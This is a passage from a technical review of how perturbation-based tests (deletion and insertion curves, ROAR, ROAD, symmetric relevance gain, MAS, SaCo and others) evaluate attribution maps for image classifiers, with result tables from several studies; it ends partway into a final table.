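In *AIM* (Adversarial Information Masking), Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) replace pixels with values from an adversarial copy of the same image. They make the copy in ten steps, each moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error while keeping it close to its original value. They set the limit on this change so that accuracy falls to about chance when the whole copy replaces the original. They then copy over only the pixels that a map ranks highest or lowest.

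They compared this with zeros and ROAD-style interpolation on three image datasets and three convolutional networks. Each score below is the average loss of accuracy when the most relevant inputs are replaced first, divided by the loss when all inputs are replaced. A higher score indicates a better map.

| Map | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
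| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.826 |
| Random | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

When zeros replace the removed inputs, Grad-CAM does no better than a random order, and the fine-grained gradient maps do better. With adversarial values or interpolation, Grad-CAM clearly beats the random order and also does better than the gradient maps. The scores vary by roughly 0.1 between datasets and networks, so the smaller gaps mean little. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if scattered selections get better scores with zeros because of the damage they cause.

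Hsieh and colleagues instead check replacement values by removing the top inputs of a random ranking, then its bottom inputs, and measuring the gap between the two accuracy curves. On images, the gap was 0.000 with adversarial values, 0.022 with interpolation and −0.001 with zeros. But the top and bottom of a random ranking are both random selections, so the gap should average zero even if the replacement adds artefacts. Zeros pass this check even though they make Grad-CAM look no better than chance.

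They also measured how well the rankings of explanation methods agreed between the two orders of removal. Adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 settings across images, sound and brain recordings. For images, adversarial values were best in 5 of 9 settings, but interpolation was better on ImageNet with all three networks. The experiments didn't include transformers.

Despite its name, adversarial information masking hides very little. A person can usually still see a dog in the image after the replacement, but accuracy falls because the new values push the network towards other answers. The test therefore shows which regions are most vulnerable to small adversarial changes, and these may not be the regions the network used to identify the dog.

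## Retraining the network on perturbed inputs

A tester can train a network on images that contain the replacement value, instead of looking for a value that suits an existing network. The perturbed test images then resemble the training data, so a fall in accuracy is easier to attribute to missing information.

### Remove and retrain

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. It has four steps:

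1. Train a network on the original images, and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, the ones its map ranks highest, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from photographs in ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each setting.

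The random control shows why the researchers thought retraining was necessary. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Missing information therefore accounted for only about 13 of the 76 points the original network lost.

The main result, which surprised many people who used attribution maps, was that gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking, on all three collections and at every share of pixels removed. SmoothGrad didn't help. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the attributions across those copies. This result is now mostly of historical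 interest, because later work found several reasons why ROAR can give good maps bad scores.

### A different question

The retrained network didn't make the predictions that the map explains. ROAR therefore measures what information is left in the data for a new network, not what the original network relied on.

Suppose each example has three features. Features a and b always match the label, c is noise, and the two labels are equally common. The original network uses only a and guesses if a is missing.

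| Feature | Delete it, original network | Delete it, retrain | Keep only it, retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, which the network uses | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| b, a copy the network ignores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c, noise | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Only the test without retraining identifies a. With retraining, deleting a does not lower performance because the new network learns to use b, so a perfect map that marks a gets the same score as a useless one that marks c.

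Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend repeating the test with different fractions of the inputs removed, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy is gone. This would show that the inputs are redundant, but not which copy the original network used.

The ROAR paper's own demonstration has a similar ambiguity. It uses data with 16 features that all contain a shared noise signal, only four of which also contain information about the label. The 12 uninformative features were ranked first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed. With retraining, it held up until all 12 were gone, which the paper presents as proof that ROAR recognizes a bad ranking. But a linear model fitted to such data will normally use the 12 noise features to subtract the noise from the other four. The original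 model therefore probably did rely on them, as the test without retraining indicated, while ROAR correctly measured how much information about the label remained in the data.

### Points and regions after retraining

Without retraining, deleting scattered pixels can hurt a network more than deleting a connected region of the same size. Retraining reverses this. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared deleting random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same area, on photographs of 200 bird species. Neither selection contains any information about the network. These are the accuracies after retraining:

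| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can adapt to the borders around scattered holes and use the pixels between them, but it can't recover a bird's head that is missing entirely.

Since lower accuracy counts as better, ROAR favours maps whose top pixels lie close together. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Across unblurred maps, a linear fit on raggedness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect for its method, which matched Grad-CAM on ROAR once its maps were smoothed.

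Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. It could still improve the ranking by averaging out noise, so the gains from blurring don't prove that the test is flawed. The random rectangles are better evidence of a flaw, since there is no ranking to improve.

This bias may have contributed to the 2018 result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels from all over the image. Their random control removed scattered pixels, so it was a poor match for those two methods. A control that removed random regions would have been harder for them to beat.

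### When the outline gives away the answer

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2019. If a map marks exactly the pixels of an obelisk, deleting them leaves an obelisk-shaped hole. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that for classes such as obelisk and sunglasses, the shape of the masked area conveys a lot about the class.

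Scattered masks have no recognizable outline, but their pattern can still encode the class. For example, a method could hide one particular pixel in every picture of a cat and a different pixel in every picture of a dog. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that methods which train a selector and a predictor together can encode the class by selecting at most one feature per example.

Ordinary attribution methods have no such incentive, but their masks also contain information about the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on masks of CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) also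 found class information in masks on artificial logic problems, most consistently when the answer depended on combinations of inputs.

Leakage raises the retrained network's accuracy, which makes a map look worse when the tester deletes its highest-ranked pixels and better when the tester keeps them. Rong and colleagues describe a map that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. This map explains nothing but would get a perfect preservation score after retraining. A random mask leaks nothing, so in ROAR it has an unfair advantage over a map that marks the object correctly.

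### ROAD and noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues analyse the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. More information about the class generally allows higher accuracy. With two equally common classes, the best possible classifier with half a bit of information about the class is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

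Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion and filling. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask, which is the part a tester wants to measure. The second term is what the mask reveals on its own. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image. If the holes are plainly visible, this third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

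Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a blank background, and the map marks the object perfectly. Deleting the object leaves only background, so the first term is 0. The position of the mask determines the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the hole is black, the third term is 0, the total is 1 bit, and the retrained network can classify every image correctly. If the filling hides the hole completely, the third term is 1 bit, the total is 0, and accuracy falls to chance, as it should for a perfect map.

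The remedy is therefore to fill in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each of the four direct neighbours by 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones by 1/12. If one direct neighbour has the value 120 and the other seven neighbours have 60, the missing pixel becomes 70. When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's equation includes the other's value, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that the network can't recognize filled pixels by their exact averages.

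Rong and colleagues compared this filling with mean-colour filling, using eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the rank correlation between the orderings of the methods under different versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least relevant first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
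| Retrained against not retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against not retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changed the ordering of the methods once the removed pixels were filled in better, so the resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), omits it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The orderings agree, but the networks still differ in accuracy. With half the pixels removed in the order given by smoothed integrated gradients, the retrained network was right 67.5% of the time and the original network 45.6%. The filled images therefore still differ somewhat from those the original network was trained on. On Food-101, the new filling improved the agreement between the two removal orders with retraining but slightly reduced it without retraining, which is the setting ROAD uses. Rong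 and colleagues note that the methods' curves often lie very close together on that dataset.

ROAD probably suits scattered points better than regions. Rong and colleagues checked that the filling was hard to detect by training a small network to spot filled pixels, but they chose those pixels at random, so most had original pixels nearby. The smears that interpolation leaves in large holes should be much easier to spot. The preference for connected masks also remains. When Song and colleagues used ROAD's filling, blurring a map improved its score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

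### Training once with perturbed examples

A milder option is to include images with random holes in the network's original training. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, altered about half the training batches by setting random single pixels and random squares to zero. The squares were up to 3 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and up to 10 on the larger photographs of ImageNet and Food-101. Training therefore covers both scattered and connected damage, but a hole large enough to remove a whole object, such as a dog, would probably still be outside the training distribution.

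This needs only one training run, however many explanation methods the tester compares. The holes don't depend on any map or class, so the network can't learn to predict the class from them. Accuracy on intact images falls slightly, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101. The tester also has to be free to choose how the network is trained, because explanations of the new network are little help in understanding an older one already in use.

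Brocki and Chung scored each map by the area between the deletion curves for the two removal orders, where higher is better. These are some of the results on Food-101:

| Map | Ordinary training | Training with holes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, with signs | 30.3 | 69.4 |
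| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

SmoothGrad-Squared ranked first with ordinary training, but signed maps were far ahead when the network was trained on images with holes. In a signed map, pixels with negative values count as evidence against the class, so deleting them should raise the class score. The score did rise in the network trained with holes, but it fell immediately in the ordinary network, probably because the damage to the image outweighed the benefit of removing that evidence.

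Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the existing network on randomly masked inputs instead of training a new one. They then delete only a random part of the top-ranked features, so the test never removes more than the fine-tuning did. *Don't be fooled* (2023) trains a separate network on masked inputs and uses it to evaluate every explanation method.

Zheng and colleagues compared their test, F-Fidelity, with ROAR on maps they had deliberately degraded with increasing amounts of noise. With Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, ROAR's deletion test almost exactly reversed the correct order, ranking noisier maps as better (a correlation of 0.99, where −1 would be right). F-Fidelity scored −0.60. When they kept the top pixels instead, both methods ranked the maps correctly. Leakage would explain this pattern, because a clean mask reveals more about the class than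 a noisy one. A preference for connected masks would not explain it, since that should have favoured the cleaner Grad-CAM maps whether the top pixels were deleted or kept.

### The sign problem

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that negative scores cause a further problem for ROAR (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026). ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image longest. These pixels often show part of the object, and a retrained network can learn to use them.

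Handwritten digits illustrate this. A 7 contains a stroke that looks like a 1. In a picture of a 1, this stroke gets a positive score, so ROAR deletes it. In a picture of a 7, the stroke is evidence for 1 and may get a negative score, in which case ROAR leaves it in place. The stroke alone could originally mean either digit, but after deletion it appears only in the 7s, so the retrained network can use it to identify them with certainty.

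Cai and colleagues offer a general proof that such shared features become more informative after deletion, but the proof relies on an approximation, and the effect can reverse. Suppose three classes are equally common, and a stroke appears in every 1, a tenth of the 7s and no image of the third class. Before deletion, the stroke provides 0.13 bits of information about whether a digit is a 7. After it is deleted from the 1s, it provides only 0.05 bits.

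Even evidence for the correct class can get a negative value in the map if the map explains the class's probability, which also depends on the other classes' scores. For example, if dog and wolf both score 2 without the fur, and the fur adds 1 to dog's score and 2 to wolf's, the probability of dog falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the signs and delete the largest scores of either kind first. Another is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and retrain. Cai and colleagues compared this second option with ROAR on two sets of small photographs, leaving 10% of the pixels each time. These are the retrained networks' accuracies:

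| Map | CIFAR-10, lowest scores left (ROAR, lower is better) | CIFAR-10, highest scores left (higher is better) | STL10, lowest scores left (ROAR, lower is better) | STL10, highest scores left (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 63.3% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Gradient | 74.1% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 60.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

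Every map did worse than random on ROAR, as in 2018, meaning that the pixels with the most negative scores were more useful to a new network than random ones. For gradient maps and SmoothGrad, these pixels were also slightly more useful than those with the highest scores. This can happen because the sign of a gradient shows only whether making a pixel brighter would raise the class score, not whether the pixel supports the class.

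The sign problem also casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose scores are never negative. But Hooker and colleagues had also squared the other maps, which made them only slightly better than random. The sign problem therefore explains the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad less well than it explains why the other maps, before squaring, did worse than a random ranking.

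Hooker and colleagues also tested keeping the top pixels, and found that this test barely distinguished between methods. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) replies that ROAR seemed more discriminating only because the comparison mixed maps with and without signs.

### Cheaper retraining

Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation by fine-tuning the original network on altered images instead of training a new one. In the fastest version, they adjust only the last layer, using 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual training passes, which makes the test about 100 times faster. This also keeps the test closer to the network being explained, because the earlier layers don't change. In the example with features a and b, the last layer can't start using b unless the frozen layers already pass it on.

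They ran this version on ImageNet in two ways, first removing either the parts of the image with the lowest scores or those with the largest absolute scores. The overall result is the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better. Smoothed integrated gradients add noise to the images along the path from the baseline.

| Map | ResNet50, lowest-scoring 40% removed (higher is better) | ResNet50, largest 40% removed (lower is better) | Overall, ResNet50 | Overall, Swin transformer |
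|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 36.4% | 32.7% | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0% | 22.6% | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9% | 25.7% | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.6% | 22.3% | 30.1 | 30.1 |

SmoothGrad has a weakness that is not visible in the overall figure. Removing its lowest-scoring pixels from ResNet50's images did more harm than removing random pixels, presumably because many of the lowest-scoring pixels had large negative scores. SmoothGrad's positive overall result comes entirely from the test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first. Anyone using this test should therefore report the curves for both removal orders.

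Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but hardly better than random on the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the method and give the function (x₁ − x₂)² as an example. At the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give both variables a score of zero, although setting either one to zero would change the output from 0 to 1. The noise in the smoothed version moves the path off the straight line, so the two effects no longer cancel.

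That explanation is plausible, but the reasoning is partly circular. When integrated gradients ranked first in the smaller experiments, Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that their tests worked, because theory predicted it. When the method failed on the transformer, they blamed the method rather than the test. Integrated gradients also had an advantage in these tests because they replaced removed pixels with the same baseline value that the method uses to compute its scores.

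## Whether the scores rank explanation methods reliably

Researchers mostly use deletion and insertion scores to decide which explanation method is best. A table of these scores is informative only if the ranking of the methods would stay the same after a reasonable change to the test, such as replacing deleted values differently or using larger regions.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher and colleagues ranked the same methods under 40 versions of the test, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The versions covered every combination of four numbers of superpixels per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), five replacements, and two ResNet50 networks that differed only in their training. The methods were LRP, integrated gradients, gradient times input, and gradient maps with and without smoothing. The control was a random order.

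Removing the most relevant superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. The disagreement reached the top places. This is how three of the methods ranked with two of the replacements:

| Replacement | Removed first | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content from a training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
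| Content from a training image | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranked first in two versions of the test and last in the other two, so the choice of version could make the method look either best or worst.

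Counting different rankings is a crude measure, because swapping the two worst methods counts as much as swapping the two best. Blücher and colleagues therefore also measured how close each version's ranking came to the most common one, giving more weight to the top places. They then correlated this closeness with the features of the test:

| Feature of the test | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
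|---|---|---|
| Number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Replacement | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Network | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Random order's score (R-OMS) | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Sorting the versions at random would give a correlation of about 0 ± 0.16. The number of superpixels predicts the ranking at least as well as the replacement does, even though the comparison favors the replacement. The five replacements have no natural order, so Blücher and colleagues reported the highest correlation across all possible orders. These results suggest that the size of the unit deserves as much attention as the replacement, though papers often discuss the replacement at length and mention the size only in passing.

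However, a ranking close to the most common one could still be wrong. If most of the 40 versions had the same flaw, it would affect the most common ranking too.

### The symmetric relevance gain

The random order's score predicts the ranking because it limits how far apart the methods can be. Let R be the area under the curve for a random order. When the most relevant inputs go first, a faithful map gives a low area. The area can't fall below 0, so a map can beat the random order by at most R. When the least relevant inputs go first, a faithful map gives a high area. The area can't exceed 1, so a map can beat the random order by at most 1 − R.

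If the replacement quickly destroys the prediction, R might be 0.2. All the methods that beat chance then score between 0 and 0.2 on the most-relevant-first test, so small chance differences can decide their order. In the experiment, the gaps between methods widened as R increased when the most relevant superpixels were replaced first (a correlation of 0.88) and narrowed as R increased when the least relevant were replaced first (−0.92).

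Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to add the two margins over the random order, which gives the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

R cancels because the random order is the lower edge of one margin and the upper edge of the other. Moving it makes one margin larger and the other smaller by the same amount. These invented scores for two maps, A and B, show how this can settle a disagreement:

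| Replacement | Map | R | M | L | R − M | L − R | SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | A | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean colour | B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion model | A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion model | B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

With mean colour, B scores better when the most relevant inputs are removed first, and A scores better when the least relevant are removed first. With the diffusion model, both results reverse. A has the higher SRG both times because the test it wins separates the methods more than the test B wins.

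Across the 40 versions, SRG reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements were swaps between neighbouring low-ranked methods. The scores also became steadier. For LRP, the variance was 0.0110 for R − M and 0.0128 for L − R, but only 0.0005 for their sum. The sum is steady because changes in the two margins offset each other almost perfectly, with the three variances implying a correlation of about −0.98. The algebra alone doesn't guarantee a steady sum, since L and M still depend on the replacement.

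SRG may also reduce the advantage that scattered maps have in deletion tests. The top k inputs share their borders with the remaining inputs, so both removal orders create the same total number of borders over a full run. If every border lowered the output by a fixed amount, L and M would fall equally. A map with an M of 0.30 and an L of 0.60 might drop to 0.20 and 0.50, which would improve its deletion score but leave its SRG at 0.30. In real networks the two drops won't match exactly, because a border can barely lower an output that is already close to zero, and the experiment didn't test this.

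Samek and colleagues had already discussed a measure similar to SRG in an appendix, and Brocki and Chung had also scored maps by the area between the two curves. The drawback of SRG is that a single number doesn't show which test a map passed. In the earlier toy network that outputs half of max(a, b) plus half of c·d, one ranking did better on deletion and the other on insertion, yet both have an SRG of 0, the same as a random order. It is therefore better to report L and M as well.

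Blücher and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on 25 superpixels, filling the gaps by simple inpainting. Shapley values, the fair-division scores that SHAP estimates, had the highest SRG, 0.47, when they were computed with the same inpainting as the test. They scored 0.40 when computed with mean colour, so matching the test's replacement raised their score by about 0.07. LRP scored 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.23. The Shapley values had another advantage in both cases, because they scored the same 25 superpixels that the test removed, whereas LRP's pixel scores had to be averaged.

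### Scores that use the size of attributions

SRG, like ordinary deletion and insertion, uses only the order in which a map ranks the inputs. Two maps that rank the pixels the same way therefore get the same score, even if one gives a single pixel 90% of the total attribution and the other spreads it almost evenly. People looking at the two heat maps would draw very different conclusions.

Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, propose Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which penalizes this mismatch. In the insertion version, the tester inserts pixels in order of importance and plots two curves, the class probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the inserted pixels' share of the map's total attribution. The score is the area under the probability curve minus the area between the two curves.

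Suppose a map gives four pixels the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the network's output rises in exact proportion. Adding 0.25 to every value keeps the order but changes the shares:

| Pixels inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled class probability | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of attribution, original map | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of attribution, 0.25 added | 0 | 0.425 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 1 |

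The average class probability is 0.70 for both maps, so ordinary insertion gives them the same score. The original map has no penalty and still scores 0.70. The altered map has a penalty of 0.10, its average gap, and scores 0.60.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. On a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.992 on ordinary insertion, and guided backpropagation scored 0.975. But the integrated gradients map was noisier, so its penalty was 0.183, compared with 0.067 for guided backpropagation. Subtracting the penalties put guided backpropagation ahead, by 0.908 to 0.809. Walker and colleagues treat this reversal as a correction. However, guided backpropagation's maps barely change when a tester randomizes the network's weights, so a clean map may be easier to read without being more faithful.

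MAS was also more consistent. Walker and colleagues measured how often a score put three kinds of map in the same order on different ImageNet photographs, where 1 means always. For a ResNet-101, MAS raised this figure from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. But they chose the three maps for their large visual differences, so a measure of graininess that didn't use the network could be just as consistent. Subtracting the ordinary deletion score from the ordinary insertion score also raised consistency, to 0.657, which supports the case for combining the two tests. On satellite images, however, the difference was less consistent than deletion alone (0.071 against 0.181).

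Redundant evidence can also make the insertion and deletion versions of a test rank the same two maps in opposite orders. If either of two dogs is enough for the answer "dog", inserting the first brings the output to its maximum. A map that splits the credit evenly between the dogs then receives a penalty, because only half its attribution has been inserted, while a map that gives all the credit to one dog receives none. In the deletion version, the evenly split map receives the smaller penalty.

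Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, use the size of attributions differently. Their score, SaCo, also drops the cumulative removal on which the other tests depend. In a cumulative test, the tester removes the sky only after removing the elephant, so the curve never shows what removing the sky alone would do. SaCo has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels by attribution and cut the list into equal bands, usually ten.
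2. Replace one band at a time with the image's mean value, leaving all the others intact, and record the drop in the class probability.
3. Compare every pair of bands. If the band with more attribution causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between their attributions. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

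Suppose three bands have total attributions of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first band causes a larger drop than the other two, as it should, which adds the differences in attribution, 3 and 5. The second band should cause a larger drop than the third but doesn't, which subtracts 2. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

SaCo and MAS use attribution magnitudes differently. Adding a constant to every pixel's attribution raises the total of each equal-sized band by the same amount, so the differences between bands, and the SaCo score, don't change. SaCo also checks only which of two drops in the model's output is larger, not whether the drops are proportional to the attributions.

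On three image collections and three vision transformers, SaCo scored random maps close to zero. Older scores sometimes ranked the random map above published methods, including a version of LRP. SaCo's rank correlation with the older scores was about 0.2, while the older scores' average correlation with one another was 0.48. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that SaCo measures something the older scores do not. That is plausible, but noise could also produce a low correlation.

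Rankings also depend on the number of bands. ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, ranked sixth of ten on ImageNet with 5 bands and second with 20. Another weakness is that SaCo counts ties as successes, so if the output stays exactly the same whichever single band is removed, every map scores a perfect 1. Exact ties should be rare, but this case shows that redundant evidence is as much of a problem for SaCo as for ordinary deletion.

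In a grainy map, a band is a set of scattered pixels, while in a smooth map it may be a blob or a ring. SaCo's results can therefore still depend on how the removed pixels are arranged.

### Testing the tests against known answers

These comparisons measure whether scores agree with one another. Checking whether the scores are right requires knowing which pixels the network uses, and training it on artificial images doesn't guarantee that knowledge. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge.

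They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. The main network has 17 layers and identifies the most common foreground colour in an image. To detect a colour, it runs three checks on each pixel, one each for the red, green and blue values. Each check outputs 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise:

C = max(0, I_red + I_green + I_blue − 2)

C is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels and use the count as the class score. Every foreground pixel therefore matters equally, and the background doesn't matter. Pixels of the chosen colour are evidence for the class, and pixels of other foreground colours are evidence against it.

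The researchers also built a second version to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images. Extra channels respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers through random connections. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the pixels that count for the class, then compared this ranking with the rankings from three perturbation tests. These are the rank correlations:

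| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the network reacted unpredictably, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the correct one. Insertion may have been affected most because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* found that insertion rankings change little when the replacement changes, but these results suggest that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

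The correlations for the well-behaved network fall short of 1 partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the match with an F₁ score, which depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. Suppose only the first two of four pixels matter. A map with the values 1, 1, 0, 0 gets a perfect F₁ of 1, while a map with the values 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 gets 0.71. Both put the right pixels first, so insertion gives them the same score. A correlation below 1 therefore doesn't prove that insertion scores the order of the pixels badly. The fall from 0.42 to 0.02 is stronger evidence against insertion, because F₁ was used for both networks.

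The well-behaved network also can't be used to test whether removing scattered points instead of whole regions distorts the ranking. It counts pixels regardless of their position, so removing scattered pixels does no more damage than removing the same number in one patch. A hand-built network that detects edges or textures would be a better test, and computing SRG on it would show whether SRG is accurate as well as stable.

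A method's settings also affected its results. Zhang and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.5 for F₁. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others. The ranking of integrated gradients against LIME therefore depends partly on the baseline and segmentation algorithm used.

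### Training an explainer on the test itself

If low deletion and high insertion scores define a good map, researchers can train a network to produce maps with those scores. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learn to Rank* with an explainer called AHA, which takes an image and a class and outputs a map. The classifier being explained stays fixed.

The main obstacle is sorting, because small changes to a map usually leave the order of its pixels the same but occasionally swap two of them abruptly, which gives training no smooth slope to use. AHA trains with a soft order instead, in which a region can be, for example, 60% inside the top ten. The image then shows a blend of the original region and its replacement. Training adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area.

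AHA outputs a score for every pixel, but its training deletes and inserts grid squares between 8 and 32 pixels wide. Schinagl and colleagues avoided single pixels partly because of the computation required. They also expected that an explainer trained on single pixels would exploit fine-grained weaknesses of the classifier. They therefore randomly varied the grid's size and position during training and penalized isolated peaks in the map.

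Their most useful comparison tests the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. TIS and ViT-CX hide image patches to see how the model's output changes, and MDA optimizes the order of patches separately for each image. Higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD, least minus most relevant first | MAS, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
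| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 |

AHA was trained on the kind of score in the first column, and much of its lead disappears on tests that differ from its training. It leads TIS by 0.151 on the first-column score, but by only 0.012 when ROAD's interpolation fills the gaps instead. On MAS, MDA came first. In a separate test on 50,000 photographs, Schinagl and colleagues dimmed each image according to its map, and the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 16% with AHA's maps and 11% with TIS's. AHA is still a good method, and it takes 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 13.6 for MDA.

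Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a similar explainer, Ra-NEM, on single pixels. At each training step, they keep only the map's top k pixels, for a random k, and fill the rest with zeros, blur or noise. They reward the explainer if the classifier's prediction stays the same. This works because the average result over all values of k is the area under the insertion curve. They wrote that they knew of no earlier method that optimized the curves directly, but AHA and MDA had already done so.

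They scored each method by insertion minus deletion on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. NEMt is an earlier explainer that selects pixels without ranking them.

| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
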